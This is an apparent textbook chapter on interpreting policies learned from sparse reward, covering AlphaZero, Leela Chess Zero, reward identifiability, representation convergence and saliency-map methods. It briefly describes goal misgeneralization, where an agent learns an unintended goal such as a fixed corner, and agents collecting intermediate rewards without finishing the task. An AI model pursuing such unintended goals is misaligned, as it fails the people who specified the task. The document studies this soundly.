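# Interpreting policies learned from sparse reward without human-supplied structure

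## Learning a policy from sparse reward, and what humans still supply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act on its environment, such as a chess game, a maze or a simulated robot. It learns from a numerical signal called reward. In many tasks the reward is sparse, which means that it is zero at almost every step and arrives only at a rare event, such as the end of a game. Agents trained on sparse reward have beaten the strongest programs at chess, shogi and Go without copying human games. Their skill is stored in the weights of a neural network, which are millions of numbers that no person wrote or can simply read. Interpretability research tries to turn those numbers into something people can understand and check. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that this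 is difficult because people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

### A reward that comes last

At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state. The rule that maps states to probabilities of actions is the policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the network. (An agent that sees only part of the state has to act on that observation instead.) The return is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onwards,

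$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return to expect from that state if the agent keeps following its policy. Training looks for the weights that maximise the expected return from the start, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[G_0]$.

An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and moves one square at a time. Reaching the opposite corner gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. The shortest route takes eight moves and, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, has a return of $0.9^7$, about 0.48. A twenty-move route has a return of $0.9^{19}$, about 0.14. Under the best policy, a square next to the goal has value 1, a square two moves away has value 0.9, and each further move multiplies the value by 0.9. Nobody gives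 the agent these values, so training has to produce them from the single nonzero reward at the end of an episode.

Which of the twenty moves earned that number? This is the problem of credit assignment, and the plainest answer to it is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to shift the weights so that action $a_t$ becomes more likely in state $s_t$. The formula weights that direction by the return that followed. This is very crude in the grid, because every move of the twenty-move ramble gets the same weight, $\gamma^t \cdot \gamma^{19-t} = \gamma^{19}$, including the moves that led away from the goal. Good moves become more likely than bad ones only over many episodes, because they appear more often in short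 routes, which have a weight of 0.48. An episode that never reaches the corner has weight 0, so it doesn't change the policy. Practical methods subtract an estimate of $V(s_t)$ from $G_t$, which reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient, but this doesn't help an agent that has never reached the reward.

### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, gets around this crudeness by searching. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe one network with two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The policy output $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, and the value output $v$ estimates the result of the game. The weights start out random. Then a loop runs:

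1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in training consists of 800 simulated lines of play from the current position.
2. Each simulation walks down the tree of possible continuations. At every position it favours moves with a high probability under $\mathbf{p}$, a high average value so far and few visits so far. A common form of the rule picks the move with the largest $Q(s,a) + k\, p_a \sqrt{N(s)}/(1 + N(s,a))$, where $Q$ is the average value found beneath the move, $N$ counts visits and $k$ is a constant. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that value to the averages along the path.
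3. The visit counts at the root, divided by their total, form a probability distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ over moves. AlphaZero draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Random noise in the root probabilities makes it try unlikely moves too.
4. At the end of the game the rules fix the result $z$: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss over the positions played.

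The loss is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Its first term pulls the value output towards the result, and the second pulls the policy output towards the search's visit counts. The third keeps the weights small.

Suppose the policy output gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B 0.3, but the search finds that A loses a piece. Of the 800 visits, 100 go to A, 600 to B and 100 to everything else, so the target for that position is 0.125 for A and 0.75 for B. The network receives this correction only after the game, in the same update as the result, but the correction doesn't depend on who won. It singles out one move, which the policy gradient in the grid couldn't do. The agent has turned a sparse result into a dense target for itself. For chess, Silver and colleagues report 44 million training games and 700,000 updates on 4,096 positions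 each, which makes about 2.9 billion training positions, or about 65 for every game result, each with a full distribution over moves.

The search ultimately gets this information from finished games, which the rules can score. At the start $v$ is noise, so the visit counts are informative only where a simulation reaches the end of a game. Value estimates become reliable first for positions near the end, and later searches use them to improve estimates for progressively earlier positions.

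AlphaZero's policy output learns to imitate the search and is never trained directly on the game's result. A single pass through the network therefore approximates the move preferences that hundreds of simulations would produce. Explaining why AlphaZero played a move requires explaining both the network and the search around it. The search is a short program that people wrote and understand, so most of what remains unexplained is in the network. The network also makes the search very selective. In its matches, AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program that it beat without losing any of 100 games.

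The same procedure worked for all three games, but it produced a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Whether an explanation of one network also applies to another has to be tested by experiment.

### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind didn't release AlphaZero's code or weights, but it published enough detail for others to build a similar system, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019). The best-known attempt in chess is Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which volunteers started in 2018. Volunteers generate self-play games on their own computers, and a central server trains the network on those games. The project also releases its trained networks and checkpoints from the course of training (*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, 2023), so outsiders can examine the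 internals of a self-taught chess player without DeepMind's help.

Much of the detailed work concerns one Leela network, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studies this network without the search. The network processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes word fragments, so researchers can examine what it computes at a particular square.

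Leela's networks have since departed somewhat from AlphaZero's method. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) avoided the heavy compute of generating new self-play games by training new networks on stored ones from an April 2024 reinforcement learning run. The training data still contains no human moves. The strongest of these networks solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles without search, by playing its top-ranked move, so all the computation behind each move must happen in one pass through its layers.

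### How much people supply

People still built some structure into AlphaZero, so it learned chess from more than wins and losses. They built in less than they had for its predecessors, and the systems fall roughly on a scale of how much people supplied.

The top of the scale is hand-made features, quantities that an expert thinks important and programs in. The 2016 version of Stockfish scored a position as a weighted sum of such features, including material, pawn structure and king safety. NeuroChess, an earlier learning program, used a neural network but fed it 175 hand-made features. Human examples come next, as in DeepChess, which learned from a database of expert games to compare positions. Intermediate rewards are lower, such as a small reward for each captured piece, or in the grid for each step closer to the corner. They make credit assignment easier but build in somebody's opinion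 of what progress looks like, and an agent may collect them without ever finishing the task. The rules of the game and an architecture that suits it are lower still, and bare reward would be at the bottom.

| | AlphaGo | AlphaZero | Video-game agent trained from pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made features | some | none | none |
| Human examples | expert games | none | usually none |
| Intermediate rewards | none | none | often, as points |
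| Rules | given | given | not given |
| Architecture | board-shaped network, tree search | board-shaped network, tree search | image network, usually no search |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, began by imitating expert games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero dropped them. AlphaGo Zero still used the fact that a Go board keeps its meaning under rotation and reflection, and trained on eight versions of every position. AlphaZero gave that up as well, since chess has no such symmetry. (Language models trained on outcome reward belong much higher on the scale, because they start from human text.)

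AlphaZero still relies on considerable human-supplied knowledge, which Silver and colleagues list. The network's inputs and outputs have the shape of the board. The search uses the exact rules to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. The inputs include castling rights, the number of repetitions and the count of moves without progress. The typical number of legal moves sets the amount of exploration noise, and games that run too long count as draws.

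Some of the structure humans supply hardly matters. When Silver and colleagues replaced the board-shaped encoding of moves with a flat list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical. Architecture can matter more. Monroe and colleagues added a component that adapts to the geometry of a chess position, and their network needed around 60% of the size and computation to match one with a plain encoding of the squares.

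An agent that learns a video game from the screen isn't given the rules and has to learn from pixels that there are objects. In that respect it gets less human-supplied structure than AlphaZero. But the game's points often reward it every few seconds, and people chose its set of actions and built into its image network the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. So the scale isn't a strict ranking. Every agent on it also gets some structure from humans, because even a bare reward requires someone to decide what counts as success and when an episode is over.

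This inventory helps researchers judge which concepts a network learned for itself. Finding castling rights in AlphaZero's activations is little evidence of learning, because castling rights were in the input. But no input encodes king safety and no human example illustrates it, so a network that represents king safety has built the concept during training.

### Describing, explaining, predicting

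Someone interpreting a policy may want to describe what it represents, explain why it acts, or predict what it will do in a position nobody has tried. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. In chess, a description might cover whether the network represents that a king is in danger, and an explanation might cover whether that danger caused it to move a rook.

A model can predict behavior without explaining it. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network called Maia-3 on human games, and it predicts the move a person actually played 57.1% of the time. That was the best result so far, but it doesn't explain why people play as they do. A description of what a network represents can also fail to explain its moves, because the network may carry information it doesn't use to choose them. And a correct explanation of one move may be too narrow to predict the next. For safety, the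 most important aim is arguably to predict what a network will do in unfamiliar situations. This is also the hardest aim to test, because the tests can only cover situations somebody thought of.

All three aims use the same few terms. An *activation* is a number that the network computes internally for one input, or a list of such numbers, such as those for one square at one layer. A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one property of the input. This differs from the hand-made features of older chess programs, which people define in advance. A *concept* is a property that a person can state or teach, such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once. How well the network's features match human concepts has to be tested. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as finding the squares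 a knight can reach and checking them for undefended pieces.

Observing activations shows only correlations. To learn what causes a move, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. This is called an *intervention*, and there are three main kinds.

Deleting an activation means replacing it with zero or with its average over many positions. If the preferred move changes, this suggests the network was relying on that activation. But the network may never produce a zero there in play, so the move may have changed only because later layers received an unusual input. If the move stays the same, the network may still have been using the activation, because another part of the network could do the same job.

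Swapping in, or activation patching, avoids the strange values. The researcher runs the network on two boards that differ in one respect, such as the position of a single pawn, and copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the network then chooses the move it chose on the first board, that activation carried the relevant difference. The method needs pairs of well-matched boards, which are awkward to make for Leela because the original network also takes past positions as input. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) therefore uses a version that plays equally well but was fine-tuned to take only the current board as input.

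Adding a feature means pushing the activations along its direction and checking whether behaviour shifts as expected, for instance whether increasing "king in danger" leads to more defensive moves. If it does, the direction can influence the policy, but the policy may not use it in ordinary play.

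## What the reward leaves undetermined inside the policy

AlphaZero's only external feedback on its play is the result of each game. The result is a loss, a draw or a win, so it carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) A recorded human game with 80 moves, counting both players, and about 35 legal choices at each move can carry far more, at most $80 \times \log_2 35$, or about 410, bits.

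Real games provide less information than the maximums of 1.6 bits per result and 410 bits per human game. The information in a result is its entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which reaches 1.6 bits only when all three results are equally likely. If 80% of self-play games are draws and each side wins 10%, the entropy is 0.92 bits. A human game provides much less than 410 bits to a learner that can already guess most of the moves.

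*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes the same comparison for language models. A task that ends in success or failure gives at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt can run to more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments). Training on text offers up to 16 bits per token early on and about 3 later. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn from the signal.

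### Why the bound doesn't cap self-play

The results of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games contain at most 70 million bits, or about 9 megabytes, but the network can learn more than that about chess because the rules already determine who wins from every position under perfect play. A player with unlimited computing power could work all of this out without seeing any results. In self-play, the program computes even the results from the rules and its own moves. AlphaZero's computing time is limited, and training stores the products of a great deal of computation in the weights.

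*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that deterministic processing adds essentially no information under either Shannon's measure or Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces an object). AlphaZero's rules and training algorithm are short, so by these measures its network has learned almost nothing, which is clearly wrong. The paper proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data.

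One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. Patterns emerge that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computation can ignore these patterns and run the rules, but a limited observer predicts better by learning the types of pattern and how they behave. Concepts such as a passed pawn or an exposed king plausibly help in the same way in chess, by making it possible to anticipate consequences that take too long to calculate.

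The bound limits how much people can specify through results alone. The rules, the search, the architecture and the random starting weights determine the rest, and a win does not fix which shortcuts the network uses or how it stores them.

### One policy, many internal codes

Suppose a layer produces activations $h$ and the next layer multiplies them by a matrix $W$. Take any invertible matrix $M$, replace $h$ with $Mh$, and replace $W$ with $WM^{-1}$. Then

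$$(WM^{-1})(Mh) = Wh$$

and everything downstream is unchanged. The network plays exactly the same moves with different numbers inside.

For instance, one unit might hold the danger to the king, $d$, and another the lead in material, $m$, while the next layer computes a score for defending, $2d - m$. If the two units instead hold $d + m$ and $d - m$, the next layer can compute the same score as $0.5(d+m) + 1.5(d-m)$. Neither unit now responds to king danger alone, so the original unit labels no longer apply, and a researcher who inspects single units will miss king danger. A linear probe still finds it, because half the sum of the two units is $d$.

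Many layers limit this freedom because they apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so mixing units before that step generally changes the result. Barez and colleagues describe such layers as having a privileged basis, meaning that individual units are meaningful axes. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to, has no such axes, so rotating it preserves the computation. AlphaZero's penalty on large weights discourages extreme stretching but is also unaffected by rotation.

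Two networks can also compute the same move in different ways, which is a deeper difference. Barez and colleagues use "weak universality" for the claim that separately trained networks converge on the same algorithms, and "strong universality" for the claim that their representations converge too. They find better support for the weak claim, in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models.

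### One policy, many rewards

Behaviour also leaves open which reward a policy is optimal for. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the following change, called potential-based shaping, never alters the set of optimal policies:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and $\Phi$ is any function of the state that equals zero where an episode ends. Over a whole episode, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels with the $-\Phi(s')$ at the next step, which is discounted by one more factor of $\gamma$, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every route from the same starting state loses the same amount, so the best route does not change.

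In the five-by-five grid, let $\Phi(s)$ be the value of each square under the best policy (1 next to the goal). The shaped reward for a step towards the goal is then 0, including the last step, where the original reward of 1 becomes $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. For a step away from the goal, the shaped reward is $-0.19\,\Phi(s)$. The shaped reward therefore gives nothing for reaching the corner and only penalizes moves in the wrong direction, yet it has the same optimal policies as the original reward.

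In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show how much of the reward an observer could recover from unlimited data of several kinds. A complete optimal policy, including all ties between equally good actions, narrows the reward only to those that make the same actions optimal. That set is larger than the one shaping gives. For any choice of state values, one can build a reward under which the observed actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short.

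An agent's mistakes help identify its reward. Suppose the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$, where $A$ is the action's advantage relative to the best action (zero or negative) and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers good actions. We can then infer from how often the agent makes each mistake how much worse it is than the best action. This determines the reward except for shaping and for shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep its average the same.

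Two further theorems matter more for prediction. If the observer sees only the episodes of an optimal agent, the reward in states the agent never visits is almost unconstrained; it only has to avoid making it attractive to go there. And if an action's consequences change in a new environment, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives that action any expected reward one likes in the new environment. (This last theorem needs rewards that depend on the state an action leads to.)

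These theorems concern the rewards that would explain a policy. They don't show that the network contains a reward or anything else worth calling a goal.

### Two goals that training cannot separate

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a coin, which is in the top-right corner in every training episode. "Reach the coin" and "reach the top-right corner" then assign the same reward to every step the agent could take. Their returns are equal, so their policy gradients are too, and more episodes like these would provide no evidence about which of the two the agent has learned.

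Two policies that were both perfect in training behave differently once the coin is moved to the top-left corner. A policy that heads for the coin goes straight up and reaches it in four moves. A policy that heads for the top-right corner needs eight moves, four up and four right, in any order. If it picks evenly between up and right whenever both bring it closer, it crosses the top-left square only when its first four moves are all up, which happens in one episode out of 16.

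If the coin is always in the same place during training, an agent can earn the reward by learning either to reach the coin or to reach that place. Which goal it learns depends on factors the reward doesn't determine, such as whether the network learns to detect the coin's colour more readily than the agent's own position. Researchers have trained agents that learn an unintended goal in this way, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Moving the coin during training would separate these two goals, but it wouldn't separate "reach the coin" from "reach the yellow thing" unless somebody also added another yellow object.

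### Natural abstractions

The reward leaves much open, but the environment may still lead the network to learn concepts that a person would recognise. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposes that most high-level human concepts are natural, meaning that very different learners would arrive at roughly the same ones.

The argument has two premises. The first is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that a summary much smaller than the system itself can capture the information about it that matters far away. For example, predicting how a tank of gas will push on a piston requires knowing its pressure, but not the positions of its molecules. The second is that a wide variety of learners will find these summaries and reason with them. Humans are one such learner, so their concepts should be among those that other learners find.

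The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguishes the claim that some abstractions are useful from the claim that only one set is natural, and cites competing scientific schools as evidence against uniqueness. Two good theories can fit the same data, and only uniqueness would guarantee a match with human concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed critique, separates the hypothesis from one mathematical account of it, in which an abstraction is information that a system holds redundantly. It also criticises the research programme's progress and methods.

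Wentworth's proposed test was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in any environment and write them in a standard format. Much of the later work listed in Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* is theory, including work by Wentworth and David Lorell on variables that stay stable across different ways of describing the world. Such theory can show under what conditions two learners should agree, but someone still has to check whether a given network meets them.

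The hypothesis implies that a learner that has seen only chess will share many concepts with human players, since both play by the same rules. Material and pawn structure, for example, should appear because they summarise what still matters many moves later. But the first premise concerns the physical world, and chess, as an invented game, might abstract less well. A network that calculates differently from a person may also find other summaries useful.

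### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the stronger claim that neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable. They compare networks by the similarities between their representations of pairs of inputs, $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$, where $f(x)$ is the network's activation vector for input $x$. Rotating all the activation vectors together leaves these similarities unchanged, so the comparison can't distinguish networks that differ only by a rotation, although stretching the vectors does change the similarities.

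"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why networks might converge on similar representations. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also give a proof for an idealised world of discrete events. Each kind of observation, such as images or text, is a one-to-one, deterministic function of the events. A learner that distinguishes observations occurring close together in time from random pairs ends up, under mild conditions, with

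$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

where $P(x_a \mid x_b)$ is the probability of seeing $x_a$ near $x_b$. One-to-one observations preserve probabilities, so a learner of images and a learner of text get the same similarities. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the agreement between modalities follows directly from this premise. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof fails when observations lose information, as a caption does.

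Huh and colleagues mainly measure agreement between two networks by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both and calculating the share in common. Across 78 vision models, the more capable ones agreed more with each other. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that shows strong agreement.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) weakened the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by showing that wider or deeper networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. When they corrected for this with a baseline from randomly permuted data, agreement on overall geometry largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours survived. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the disappearance can come from how the correction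 treats the best score over many layers, so whether networks agree on overall geometry is still open.

The surviving agreement may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour test between images and text with more candidates. The share of ten nearest neighbours that the networks had in common fell from 13.5% with 1,024 candidates to 0.8% with 15 million. Agreement between networks of the same modality stayed stable as the pool grew. In a small pool, both networks may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available, whereas in a large pool the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make.

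*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical concern that alignment may partly reflect spurious correlation. It suggests examining how a system uses its representations in a task, which comes close to recommending interventions.

The Platonic representation hypothesis gives less reason to expect convergence in AlphaZero than its name suggests. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that do well at many tasks, whereas each AlphaZero network plays a single game. They say special-purpose systems may take shortcuts detached from reality. Their proof doesn't transfer easily either, because its similarities depend on how often observations occur together, and a self-taught player generates its own positions, which differ from those in human games. Nearly all the evidence also comes from networks trained on photographs and text that people made, so some of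 the convergence may come from that shared source. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) moves closer to agents by studying networks that predict how actions change a state, a setting it describes as largely unexplored.

Under the related diversity hypothesis, readable features depend on the variety of situations in training, which self-play can supply without human data. Probes of AlphaZero's activations test more directly whether the network shares concepts with human players. If the pattern Koepke and colleagues found also holds in chess, these probes should do well on broad concepts like material, even where the network and a grandmaster disagree about which of two similar positions is more dangerous.

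## Tracing a decision to parts of the observation

One way to examine a policy is to find which parts of an observation its output depends on. Researchers usually show the result as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the observation and brightest where the output depends on it most. They can make one without a list of concepts to look for, and some methods don't need access to the network's internals. The map is harder to interpret than to make, because it shows where the policy is sensitive but not which property of that region matters.

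### Gradients and blurred patches

The simplest method uses the gradient. For an output $f(x)$, such as the score of one action, the saliency of pixel $i$ is $|\partial f / \partial x_i|$, the rate at which the output changes with the pixel's brightness. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel, so the method takes little compute, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the score for moving left rises with the ball's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then levels off. If the ball's brightness is 0.9, the gradient is zero, although erasing the ball would change the score.

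Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, add that following the gradient tends to lead to images that no real game would produce. Their alternative is to hide a small part of the screen and measure how much the output changes:

1. Run the policy on the frames so far, $I_{1:t}$, and record its logits $\pi_u$, the raw scores that the network later turns into probabilities of actions.
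2. Blur the current frame around one pixel $(i,j)$. The new frame is $I_t \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$, where $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $M$ is largest at $(i,j)$ and fades out over several pixels.
3. Run the policy again on $I'_{1:t}$, the same frames with the blurred one in place of the last, and compute

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

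4. Repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 extra runs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels.

If the logits for two actions are 2.0 and 1.0, and blurring the ball changes them to 0.5 and 1.5, the ball's saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 1.25$. If blurring an empty corner changes only the first logit, to 1.9, the corner's saliency is 0.005. Blurring removes information without adding sharp edges that the network might react to, as covering the region with a grey square would. The same calculation on the value output gives a second saliency map.

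Greydanus and colleagues applied this to agents that beat human baselines at Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But before the shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works only because this opponent is deterministic. Alternatively, the policy may have followed the ball through earlier frames, since the network has a memory and the method blurs only the latest frame.

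The maps also helped to diagnose weak agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to avoid ghosts, the maps didn't highlight the ghosts. The researchers therefore checked the reward and found that it included no penalty for being caught.

To test their saliency maps, the researchers in the 2017 study trained networks to imitate an expert player. For some networks, they wrote the expert's preferred action into a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen, and for the others they filled those pixels with random values. They couldn't tell the two kinds of network apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed the difference. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this is the only case in which the 2017 study verified its maps, and that the researchers had built the correct answer into the test themselves.

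### Influence on the chosen move

A patch gets a high score if blurring it changes any of the policy's outputs, including the scores of actions the agent would not have taken. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish traps a rook and a queen by moving a bishop. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move worse, so earlier methods mark it as important. They also mark a black pawn whose removal only makes a different bishop move attractive.

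Their method, SARFA, removes one piece at a time and needs only the agent's estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action. It first turns these estimates into shares, $P(s,a) = e^{Q(s,a)} / \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$, and measures how much the chosen action $\hat a$ loses when the piece disappears, $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$. It then leaves $\hat a$ out, calculates the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, and measures how far those shares move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The saliency combines the two:

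$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose the chosen move has a value of 4 and two other moves have values of 3 and 0. Removing the queen lowers all three values by 3, which leaves the shares unchanged, so its saliency is 0. Removing a knight that supports the chosen move lowers that move's value from 4 to 1. Then $\Delta p = 0.61$, $K = 1$ and the saliency is 0.76. Removing the pawn raises the worst move's value from 0 to 6. This also gives $\Delta p = 0.61$, but the other moves' shares change so much that $K$ falls to 0.27 and the saliency to 0.37. The pawn still gets about half the knight's score, so the formula reduces the effect of changes to other moves but doesn't eliminate it.

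Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. A piece that the players marked had about a 92% chance of scoring higher than one they did not. This shows that the scores agree with the players' judgment, but not that they reflect the agent's own computation. Their chess agent was mostly Stockfish, which at the time evaluated positions with hand-written rules, so the result is weak evidence about self-taught networks. Removing pieces also can't show that an empty square matters. If either of two knights is enough to defend a square, removing them one at a time may change nothing, making both look unimportant.

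### Changing the game instead of the picture

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims were proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, such as that it was aiming at a target. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game and rendered the new screen from it. This produces ordinary game screens, such as one with a wall of bricks moved, whereas blurring a patch produces a screen that would never appear in the game. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set every object's position, and trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They then wrote down three falsifiable hypotheses suggested by the maps and tested them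 with three kinds of saliency map.

The hypothesis tested in Breakout was the popular idea that the agent learns to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. If so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. But shifting the bricks to the left lowered the tunnel's saliency, and shifting them to the right raised it. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt play to different degrees, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same pattern in every case. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency never exceeded 0.29.

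The remaining hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. With blur-based maps, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13.

All three hypotheses failed, but the Amidar map correctly indicated that the agent's policy depended on the score, since random scores made the agent play worse. The map didn't show what the agent used the score for. The Breakout result is also consistent with an agent that aims at tunnels only where it usually digs them. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

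Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to build such tests into the method. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average the totals over 50 fixed screens and track the averages through training. Because the screens stay the same, any change in an object's total must come from the network's weights and not from the object's size or colour. They repeat their main results with several saliency methods and compare the totals with behaviour, for instance after recolouring the bricks in Breakout. Differences in the totals between training algorithms corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour. Beylier and colleagues accept, however, that the totals alone can't establish that a policy uses a feature.

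Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a trained network, so there is nothing to check a map against. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a program in which every step is known and which gradient methods can analyse. It reproduces the original's memory and screen exactly on 64 games. So far they have tried gradients on only one example, the path from the joystick to the screen, and they are studying the console, not a policy that plays on it.

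### Whether the maps help people

A saliency map could still be useful if it helped people anticipate an agent's behavior. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on hint pixels, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the right agent rose from 35.5% without saliency maps to 58.1% with them. The students saw the plain videos first, so some of the gain may come from a second viewing. The researchers had also designed the flaw to be visible.

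Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested whether saliency maps help people predict what a Pac-Man agent will do next. The maps showed the saliency of whole objects, measured by masking them. Plain screenshots helped people as much as the maps did.

A bad map may be worse than no map. Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players, who solved 56.7% without a map and 72.4% with SARFA's. They solved 40.8% with maps from the blur study's formula and 24.6% with maps from the formula of Iyer and colleagues. The paper describes the last result as slightly better than no map, but its own figures contradict this. Because the players were looking for the best move, the study measures how well a map helps people find the solution, not how well it explains a particular agent.

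*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent in a simple strategy game. The only group that did significantly better than the control group saw both saliency maps and bars that broke down the agent's predicted reward by type. The bars would add little for an agent rewarded only for winning, because it has just one type of reward.

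### Attribution inside a CoinRun agent

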